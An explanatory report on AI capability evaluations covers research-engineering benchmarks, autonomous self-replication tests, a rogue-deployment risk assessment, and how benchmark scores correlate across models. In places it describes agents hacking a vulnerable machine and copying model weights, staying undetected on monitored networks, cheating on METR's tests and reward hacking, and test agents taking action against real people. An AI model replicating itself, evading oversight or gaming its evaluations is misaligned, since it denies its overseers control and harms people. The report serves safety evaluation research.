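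Keeping the best of sixteen runs also requires knowing which one is best. The agent can see its score on most RE-Bench problems but not on the Scaling Law Experiment, so Google DeepMind averages the runs on that problem instead of taking the maximum. Much real research is like the Scaling Law Experiment, because nobody has a program that can pick the best of sixteen attempts.

The maximum score is also noisy. Google DeepMind runs each problem 24 times, draws bootstrap samples of 16 runs with repeats allowed, and takes the highest score in each sample. Any given run appears in about half of the samples (1 − (23/24)¹⁶ = 49%), so one lucky run out of 24 can noticeably raise a model's result.

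### When models passed the expert reference

A model had passed the reference score of 1 by November 2025. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench, and its *Model cards* page dates the model to November 18, 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on other tests, so one of their models may have passed it earlier.

The table sets these results beside the same models' GPQA Diamond and ECI scores, which come from Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page.

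| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond | ECI | RE-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | | 69.7% | | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 93% | 153 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 94% | 156 | 1.27 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 23 percentage points above the experts on science questions but only roughly matched the human solutions in research engineering, so in that sense its agent performance lagged behind its question answering. Three months later, the score on the nearly saturated GPQA Diamond had changed by one point, while the RE-Bench average had risen by 0.23 and the ECI by three points.

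Some of the RE-Bench gain may come from extra computation during the test, because Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer before it acts.

The average score of 1.04 doesn't establish that the agent equals an expert. It covers only five problems, because Google DeepMind left out the GPT-2 and Rust problems, which need internet access. The agent had 32 hours in total, and its score is mostly the best of many attempts. A score of 1 represents one human-written solution, not what a typical expert produces in eight hours.

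The average also hides an uneven improvement. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five problems, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimise LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three. Those two problems presumably raised its average above 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead looks broader. If Google DeepMind used the same five problems, an average of 1.27 means a total of 6.35. Even if Optimise LLM Foundry contributed 2 points, the other four would average 1.09.

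Google DeepMind did not treat either result as alarming. It uses RE-Bench to watch for a model that could do all the work of any of Google's teams of AI researchers at about the same cost. It sets an "alert threshold" below that level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still under it. The company reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI research much. For the same reason, a high score would not show that a model can do the rest of the job.

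Google DeepMind skipped the test for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) says that the new model excels at agent work and coding but has no meaningful new abilities relevant to severe risks. Epoch AI's figures give some reason to doubt the inference from the older model, because a model with slightly lower general ability isn't necessarily worse at engineering. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a lower ECI than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155 against 156, but scores 79% against 76% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

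### Anthropic's research suite

Anthropic built its own set of problems. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* lists six: writing fast kernels, forecasting a time series, a text-based reinforcement learning task, speeding up language model training, reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot, and writing a new compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer). Most have open-ended scores like those of RE-Bench. *RSP Evaluations*, a web summary of Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on five of them for three models.

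| Problem | What the score measures | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Best speed-up | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time series forecasting | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Language-model training | Average speed-up | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Four-legged robot | Highest score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
| New compiler | Tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

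Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on three of the five problems, while METR's estimate of the time horizon more than doubled between the same two models. Perhaps Opus 4.6 got better at finishing long tasks but not at getting the best possible result on a short one. But chance could easily account for the drops, at least for the kernels, where the score is again the best of several runs. Comparing two successive models on one suite is not enough to show that progress in research engineering has stalled or sped up.

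The results for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, are clearer. It beat both older models on all five problems and exceeded the top human performance on each. The general index also rose sharply. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, and *Over eight months of progress in two*, a commentary on the release, estimates from the company's graph that the score rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview. The commentary estimates that a gain of this size had previously taken roughly six months, and this one took two. Question answering and research engineering seem to have improved sharply together in this case.

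*RSP Evaluations* calls the suite saturated. It is saturated in a different way from GPQA Diamond, where models run into a maximum score. A speed-up has no maximum, so 399× is still better than 252×, but the practical difference is small. A calculation that originally took 1,000 seconds takes 4.0 seconds at 252× and 2.5 seconds at 399×. More importantly, once a model beats the best human result, an even higher score is little evidence of whether it can replace a researcher, which is what Anthropic wanted to find out.

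METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that most of the autonomy tests were saturated and that the verdict on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of sixteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Employees can judge things that no benchmark covers, such as whether a model's suggestions are worth following up, but the group surveyed was small and worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

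In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not yet substitute for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. A model can thus beat the best human result on every problem in a research-engineering suite while its developer still considers it unable to do a research engineer's job.

### Kaggle competitions and replicated papers

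MLE-bench tests agents on past contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. A program grades the agent's entries. The human results already exist, so evaluators can see where the agent would have placed without hiring experts. This comparison is less controlled than an eight-hour session with a hired expert. Entrants differ in skill and in the time they spend, and some winning solutions are public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

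PaperBench, as described in *SEAR*, requires agents to replicate whole AI research papers from scratch. They must work out what the researchers did, write the code, run the experiments and compare their results with the published ones. This takes more planning than a Kaggle contest, which specifies the data and the measure of success in advance, but the paper still provides the idea, the method and the target result.

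OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* system card, from December 2025, describes four tests for "AI self-improvement". Two are cut-down versions of MLE-bench (30 competitions) and PaperBench (ten papers). The third uses a set of OpenAI's own pull requests (proposed changes to its code), and the fourth is a question set called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The safety assessment therefore combines agent tasks with something closer to a static benchmark.

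Samples this small make it hard to track progress from one model to the next. An agent that would succeed in half of all such competitions could score from about 32% to 68% on a random 30 of them, using the usual 95% margin. For GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same margin is about 7 points either way. Testing two models on the same 30 competitions removes some of this noise from the comparison, but a difference of a few points between successive generations still means little.

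OpenAI reached a conclusion similar to its competitors'. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. METR could not precisely determine the time horizon of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because of cheating.

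### The tests of late 2026

Researchers have responded to saturation with harder problems. PostTrainBench, which *SEAR* also describes, tests agents on the stage of AI development that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Agents must handle fine-tuning, alignment and reward modelling (training a model to predict how good an answer is). This is closer to the daily work of an AI company than a Kaggle contest is.

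Google DeepMind publishes its Gemini 4 models' scores on new coding tests for agents alongside their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It lists no human scores for the coding tests, so readers can't use them to tell whether a model has reached expert level, but they can compare models with similar index values.

| Model | Intelligence Index | FrontierSWE 2 | SWE-sweep | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
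|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 61.2% | 9.6% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 62.3% | 3.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 65.5% | 9.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 55.0% | | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 56.3% | 2.9% | 52.0% |

The index, FrontierSWE 2 and Terminal-Bench all separate the top three models from the bottom two. But the index is a poor guide to differences among the top three. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest index of the three and the highest FrontierSWE 2 score, and on SWE-sweep it solves more than twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5, whose index is one point higher. The index includes agent tasks, so one made only of questions might be an even worse guide.

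The scaffold can matter more than any of these differences. With each company's own scaffold, Gemini 4 Neon scores 39.0% on SWE-sweep, Claude Opus 5.5 10.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 8.3%. With the same simple scaffold, they score 12.8%, 3.6% and 11.6%. Neon's lead over Sol shrinks from about 31 points to about one, and Sol moves from last place to a clear second. The first set of scores is probably the better guide to what a customer can get done. The second is much better for comparing the models themselves, although a simple scaffold may suit some models more than others.

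Google DeepMind reports "cheating-adjusted" accuracy for Terminal-Bench 4.1, the next version of the benchmark. Reward hacking is a danger in any test where an agent can see its score and has hours to raise it.

### What these tests leave out

In all of these tests, the agent works on a problem that somebody else chose. An agent optimising a training script, for example, doesn't have to decide whether a faster script is worth having. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect the first stage.

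A model could be weak at choosing questions without being weak at working autonomously, though. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts. A model can make such a prediction in a single reply. Models did poorly on METR's tasks that depend on judgment, which suggests that this ability doesn't extend very far yet.

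Feedback in RE-Bench also comes much faster than in most research. The script in Optimise LLM Foundry initially takes five minutes, so an agent could run it 24 times in two hours, and more often as it gets faster. Someone who changes the way a large model is trained may wait weeks for a result, and must decide in the meantime what to try next. Making sixteen such attempts and keeping the best would cost too much.

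Large experiments require additional skills. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers have to spread the work across many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene during training runs, often by rules of thumb. They found limited data on how well AI does this. A benchmark that tested these skills would need a lot of computing power each time a model was tested, which is probably the main reason two-hour problems are so common.

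These omissions would explain why three companies whose models do so well on research-engineering tests all report that AI cannot yet take over their research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. If agents make coding ten times faster and coding was 30% of the work, the project still takes 73% as long as before, and even faster coding could never bring that below 70%.

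## Tests of autonomous replication

Tests of autonomous replication examine whether an AI system could get computers and keep copies of itself running on them without human help. In research-engineering tests, by contrast, people provide the agent's computer, pay for it and switch it off at the end. Safety researchers worry about autonomous replication because developers can't easily shut down a system if they don't know where its copies are running. These tests are also among the oldest agent evaluations, so they provide early evidence of the gap between answering questions and working alone.

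### What counts as replication

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a study by ARC Evals, the group that became METR, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" to cover acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new problems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication more narrowly, as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs them. An agent that already has access to a second machine could meet the narrower definition without earning or renting anything.

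Evaluators usually split autonomous replication into four components: obtaining resources (computing power and the money to pay for it), obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. This is partly because every early model would have scored zero on a test of the whole process, leaving evaluators unable to tell how close any of them was. Separate tests show which skills are missing. They also let evaluators use a mock bank or cloud provider where a real one would be expensive or dangerous.

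*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capability to replicate from its propensity to try. The results below concern capability, because the evaluators told the agents what to do.

### GPT-4 in 2023

ARC Evals gave 12 tasks to four simple agents built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts, and these successes were spread over only the four easiest tasks. Some agents made partial progress on harder tasks.

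OpenAI had announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 is therefore a clear case of strong exam results with weak autonomy. Later estimates put its time horizon at about four minutes, which fits the ARC Evals result, since most steps towards replication would take a person longer than that.

Some of the gap may have come from the agents' scaffolds, which were among the first built. ARC Evals expected that further training could make agents built on the same models substantially more competent, even if the training was unrelated to replication. It also warned that its tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents. The 9 successes in 48 attempts are therefore good evidence of what those four agents could do in 2023, but weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could have done with a better scaffold.

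### RepliBench

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a much larger test with 20 families of tasks. They include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

That score is a "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a pass@10 of

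1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when p is only about 7%. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure if the question is whether a model can ever do something. But an agent that has to complete many steps in a row needs to be reliable at each one, and a 7% success rate would be of little use unless it could keep retrying without being caught.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to set up the copy and keep access to the machine it ran on.

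AISI also tests frontier models on open-ended biology questions, on which experts with PhDs score 38%. Models scored about 23% in 2022 (40% below the expert baseline), and by 2025 the best scored about 61% (60% above it). The best models passed the experts at the beginning of 2024.

| AISI test | Early result | Result in 2025 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | about 23% (2022) | about 61% | 38% |
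| RepliBench, 11 task families | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% | |

The two percentages for 2025 are nearly the same but not directly comparable, because AISI measures the biology scores against experts and gives the RepliBench trend as a plain success rate. A competent system administrator might score 95% on the simplified RepliBench tasks, in which case models would still be far behind. The figures do show that replication skills improved at least as steeply as question answering over roughly the same years.

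### Success on the parts and on the whole

Air and colleagues point out that AISI never tested the RepliBench components in one continuous run. The 11-family trend and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result therefore don't measure how often a model could complete all the components in sequence.

An agent's average success rate across stages can be much higher than its chance of completing all of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which an agent succeeded about 80%, 53% and 88% of the time at three successive stages of spreading through a test network. The average is 74%, but the chance of getting through all three stages is 0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88, or about 37%.

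The same arithmetic can make the overall score jump. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time at three of the four components and 5% of the time at the last. Its average is 73%, but its chance of completing all four is 4%. If the next model raises the last component to 90%, the average rises to 94% and the chance of completing all four rises to 77%. The overall score would therefore have shown almost no progress until the last model, even if the average had been rising steadily.

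Air and colleagues at Palisade Research found a jump of about this size when they tested the whole process. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working AI model there. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied those of a freely available model. The table gives the success rates in two ways because some models refused to take part in many runs.

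| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Each percentage in the third column is based on 36 to 85 runs. That is enough to show that Opus 4.6 scored well above Opus 4.5 (95% intervals of roughly 65–90% and 8–31%), but the exact rates remain uncertain. Air and colleagues exclude refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability but more than doubles GPT-5.4's score. Refusals rarely complicate scoring when evaluators test models on physics questions.

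All six models broke into the machine at high rates but differed much more in whether they could then get a copy running. AISI's earlier RepliBench tests showed the same weakness in the later stages. So the jump probably came from gaining one or two missing skills rather than suddenly improving at everything.

A general index barely reflects these differences. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 by definition, and outside estimates put Opus 4.6 at about 153 on Anthropic's own version of the index. If the two scales match, which they may not exactly, the index's formula predicts scores of 72% and 83% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The same two models scored 0% and 81% on the replication test. By late 2025 the best models were more than 20 points above human experts on GPQA Diamond, but GPT-5.1, released that November, failed all 85 runs it didn't refuse.

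These zeros do not show that the models cannot copy files. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model, replicated itself in 70% of attempts when the researchers gave it direct access to the target. A self-replication success rate is hard to interpret without a description of where the task starts, and rates from different studies don't belong on one graph.

### Small models on cheap devices

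In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers tested a different version of the whole process. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether freely available models could spread across household electronics, which nobody could shut off from a central point. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

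A larger open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did complete the process. It reached all eight devices in a simulated network in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). With only five trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Zhou and Freeman estimated from past progress that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

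Air and colleagues had already reported in May that Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, completed their version of the process in 33% of runs. Their test used powerful data-centre hardware and a different set of obstacles. Whether small models can replicate end to end therefore depends on the test, and neither result shows when they first gained the ability.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, called the Anthropic experiment "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman themselves treat the results as an upper bound because the machines required no login.

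Kurtzer is right that the test gives little evidence of how a model would fare on real networks. The criticism applies less to the comparison between doing individual steps and completing the whole task. The small models had the same unprotected targets as GLM-5.2 and could do many of the steps, but failed to put them together.

### Simulated services

Most replication tests leave out the people who would try to stop a replicating system. The machines Air and colleagues used each had one simple weakness and no other defences. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network. AISI says of RepliBench that a real system would have to carry out several actions in sequence without being detected, and that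 success on the simplified tasks doesn't guarantee success in real conditions.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations took sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access so that they could use the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access and the live monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its evaluations. Evaluators will presumably now rely even more on simulations, just as agents become capable enough for the details that simulations leave out to matter.

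Simulation mostly makes models look more capable than they would be outside the laboratory. Weak elicitation makes them look less capable than they are, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of their abilities. Nobody has measured the two errors well enough to say which is larger.

### From checklists to general measures

A replication checklist is most useful while models are failing it. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum by a researcher who worked with ARC Evals, explains that the group judged the risk from existing agents to be low because they failed at sufficiently simple tasks. This inference is sound because an agent that can't do the easy parts of replication can't do the whole. Passing is harder to interpret, since an agent that can do the easy parts may be close to replicating or a long way off. The post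 discusses whether its proposed tasks are set at the right difficulty, neither too early nor too late.

ARC Evals called for broader measures that change continuously as models improve. It had only 12 tasks, eight of which had no successes, so researchers had almost nothing to extrapolate from. METR's time horizon uses a far wider range of tasks, so it can show progress between successive models long before they can do anything dangerous. AISI now uses the same approach alongside RepliBench, and found that models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025.

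METR's estimate of the time horizon grew about two and a half times from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the models on either side of the jump. With a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula, that increase would raise a 16% success rate on a task to about 30%, far below the 81% that Air and colleagues observed. Both measurements could still be right, because repeated runs on one task tend to all pass or all fail. The score on a single task can therefore rise suddenly, while an average over hundreds of tasks rises smoothly. The time horizon is better for tracking general progress, but nobody could have used it in late 2025 to predict that the next model would have this particular ability.

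Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped treating replication as a threshold in its own right. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic reduced replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

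The companies' main assessments of autonomy now concern AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rates the risk from automated research as low because the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers. METR, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and agreed. OpenAI likewise judges its models against a threshold for AI self-improvement. There is a good argument for this change of focus, since the harm that copies of a model could do depends on their abilities once they are running. But a research-engineering score doesn't measure whether a model could pass a bank's identity check or keep a server running unnoticed.

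METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

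This assessment is a judgment rather than a score, so it can't be plotted against an index. It also depended on the cooperation of the companies, any of which could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Even so, its conclusion matches AISI's 2025 RepliBench finding that models were better at obtaining computers than at keeping a copy of themselves running on them.

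## Correlations between question-answering and agent scores across models

Researchers test many models on both question-answering and agent tasks to see whether the scores usually rise together, since a sharp jump on one replication test isn't enough evidence. The correlations they report range from near-perfect to almost zero, mostly because they compared very different sets of models.

### Strong agreement across a wide range of models

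The best early evidence that simple benchmarks are enough comes from Ruan and colleagues. They studied 77 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families, many with versions of several sizes. The first principal component, their measure of general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component put most weight on mathematics and coding, and the third on programming.

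They then used the components to predict scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. The formula, written here for a score p between 0 and 1, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …,

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the model's positions on the components. A fitting program chooses α and the β's. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and found that it precisely predicted the agent scores of GPT-4. This is a harder test than an ordinary correlation, because GPT-4 was much stronger than any model in the fit.

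The result is compatible with GPT-4's failures on the ARC Evals replication tasks. If all models do worse as agents than on questions, and the shortfall follows a regular curve, the formula will correctly predict a low agent score. The result is weaker evidence about long tasks, which GPT-4 could rarely finish. Ruan and colleagues also found that programming ability drove agent performance, so two models with the same general capability could still perform differently as agents.

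Epoch AI took a simpler approach with newer data, calculating the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks in a set of 15, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that is good at mathematics tends to be good at coding too. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason for combining benchmarks into the ECI.

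Epoch AI's categories are subjects, and a subject such as coding can include both short problems and long agent tasks, so the 0.68 is not the correlation between question answering and agent work. Five models is also a very small sample. If the rankings of five models on two tests were unrelated, the correlation would still be 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). Many pairs of tests have more than five models, but the individual correlations are less reliable than the median.

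### Weak agreement among similar models

Three groups that built agent benchmarks found much weaker agreement. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the short programming problems of EvalPlus with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs. All three correlations were low. Among six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88, SWE-bench Verified scores spanned a range of 30 points.

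Each developer trained its model further, in its own way, between those two measurements. Some of the 30 points may therefore reflect how much agent training a model received after it was tested on MMLU. This is part of the problem for Qin and colleagues, who wanted a test that could predict agent performance before the expensive later training. But if the goal is to compare finished models, the later training makes the correlation look worse than it would if both tests had been run on the same version of each model.

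One approach turns successful agent runs into questions. In one type, the model reads a software bug report and the first steps of a run that fixed the bug, then picks the best next step from several options. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified, even though the model never runs a command. The two comparisons don't cover quite the same models, because some developers had not released base versions of their models, so part of the improvement could come from the change in sample.

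Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on seven agent benchmarks covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and on three static benchmarks of working with long texts. They found weak correlations between the two kinds of test, and almost none for coding and tool use. The exception was a moderate correlation between one static benchmark, MRCR, and the reasoning tasks, which require calculations from long documents but no tools.

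They used an unusual statistic, which correlates the sizes of the score differences between every pair of models on each test, regardless of which model was ahead. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 68.8 on the static benchmarks and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 46.3, but Haiku led 39.1 to 32.4 on the agent tasks. The statistic uses only the differences of 22.5 and 6.7, so it does not reflect that the order reversed.

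Ranking the ten models by the average scores in the paper gives an ordinary rank correlation of 0.37 between static scores and agent scores in what Li and colleagues call the general setting. In this setting, an agent sees the tools for every kind of task at once. When agents saw only the relevant tools, the correlation was 0.75. Perhaps choosing among many tools is a skill that the static tests miss. In the general setting, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool calls on a customer-service benchmark were to tools for other kinds of task. But chance could also explain the difference between the correlations. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8 around 0.37, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 around 0.75.

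In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos from agent tasks, such as where to tap next on a phone screen. They compared the rankings of some of these models with rankings on other benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, came second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA Diamond.

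Gupta and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks do not reliably predict how well a model performs as an agent. But AgentVQA is also a static benchmark, in which the model gives one answer and takes no actions, so the 0.59 correlation is between scores on two sets of questions. GPQA consists of text, while AgentVQA depends heavily on vision. In a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers about websites and apps, 78% came from failing to locate the right element on the screen. The moderate correlation is probably due more to differences between the benchmarks in visual demands than in autonomy.

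Gupta and colleagues also compared AgentVQA with SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which models move around and handle objects in simulations. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions and SpatialWorld's physical tasks was 0.895, higher than for AgentVQA's other subjects. Along with the APTBench result, this suggests that single-reply questions can rank agents well if they test the skills the agents need, and that the format matters less than the subject.

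| Study | Models compared | Spread of the models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 for the components | 21 families, small to large | First component explains nearly 80% of variation |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair of benchmarks | Up to six years (2019 to 2025) | Median rank correlation 0.73 |
| Qin and colleagues | Several, six of them with nearly equal MMLU scores | Recent open models | Weak correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
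| Li and colleagues | 10 | One year (2025) | Rank correlation 0.37 with all tools, 0.75 with relevant tools |
| Gupta and colleagues | Some of 22 | Mostly models from 2025 and 2026 | Rank correlation 0.59 with GPQA Diamond |

### How release dates raise a correlation

The studies that found strong agreement included models of very different strength. Almost any test ranks a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so a wide range of release dates produces a high correlation between two tests even if they measure different skills.

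Suppose that five models from 2023 and five from 2026 take a question-answering test and an agent test. Every 2026 model beats every 2023 model on both tests, but within each year the two rankings are unrelated. The rank correlation across all ten models will then average 0.76, which is higher than the median Epoch AI found. But someone choosing between two 2026 models would learn nothing about their agent scores from their question-answering scores.

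In a shorter account of the analysis, Epoch AI acknowledges that wide time ranges help explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ, and gives METR's time horizons as an example. Its data on those horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, whereas Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Mixing small and large models also raises correlations. In Ruan and colleagues' data, a model's position on the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its training compute within each family.

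A partial correlation is one way to remove the effect of dates. An analyst fits a straight line that predicts the question-answering score from the release date, and another that predicts the agent score. Each model then has two residuals, which show how far it is above or below what is normal for its date on each test. The partial correlation is the correlation between these residuals. It can be calculated directly from three ordinary correlations:

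r(q,a | d) = (r(q,a) − r(q,d) × r(a,d)) / √((1 − r(q,d)²) × (1 − r(a,d)²)).

Here q is the question-answering score, a is the agent score and d is the release date.

In another invented example, the two tests have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.93 with release date. The numerator is 0.90 − 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.035 and the denominator is 1 − 0.93² = 0.135, so the partial correlation is about 0.26. The tests are therefore only weakly correlated among models released on the same date, despite their very strong correlation across all models.

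The partial correlation is sensitive to the correlation with date. It would be 0.47 if the correlation with date were 0.90, and about −0.03 if that correlation were 0.95. A good estimate therefore requires many models with accurate scores. The formula also assumes that both scores rise linearly with time, which benchmark percentages generally don't, so an analyst should first convert them to a scale such as log-odds.

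Controlling for release date can also remove too much of the correlation. Release date is a proxy for more computing power, better methods and better data, which may improve question answering and agent work through the same underlying ability. If so, the shared rise over time is evidence of a connection, and the partial correlation leaves it out. But the scores would look the same if developers had spent more each year on both kinds of skill separately, and the full correlation can't distinguish these explanations. The partial correlation is more useful to a customer comparing this month's models, because their release dates are nearly the same.

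### Narrow ranges and noise

The studies that found weak agreement between question-answering and agent scores compared models with nearly the same question-answering scores. Such small differences can't explain much of the variation in agent scores, even if the two scores are closely related across models in general.

Statisticians have a formula for this effect. If the correlation in a broad group is r, and a narrower sample has only a fraction u of the broad group's spread in question-answering scores, the expected correlation in the sample is

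r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

If the correlation between question-answering and agent scores is r = 0.80 across all models, and a subset has u = 0.2 times the full group's standard deviation in question-answering scores (both numbers are invented), the correlation within the subset is 0.16 / √(0.36 + 0.0256), or 0.26. This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter everywhere. Qin and colleagues' six models, all within two points of each other on MMLU, are an extreme case of a narrow range. Their 30-point spread on SWE-bench Verified shows that MMLU can't separate those models as agents. It doesn't show that general knowledge has little to do with agent performance, because the comparison leaves out models with much less knowledge.

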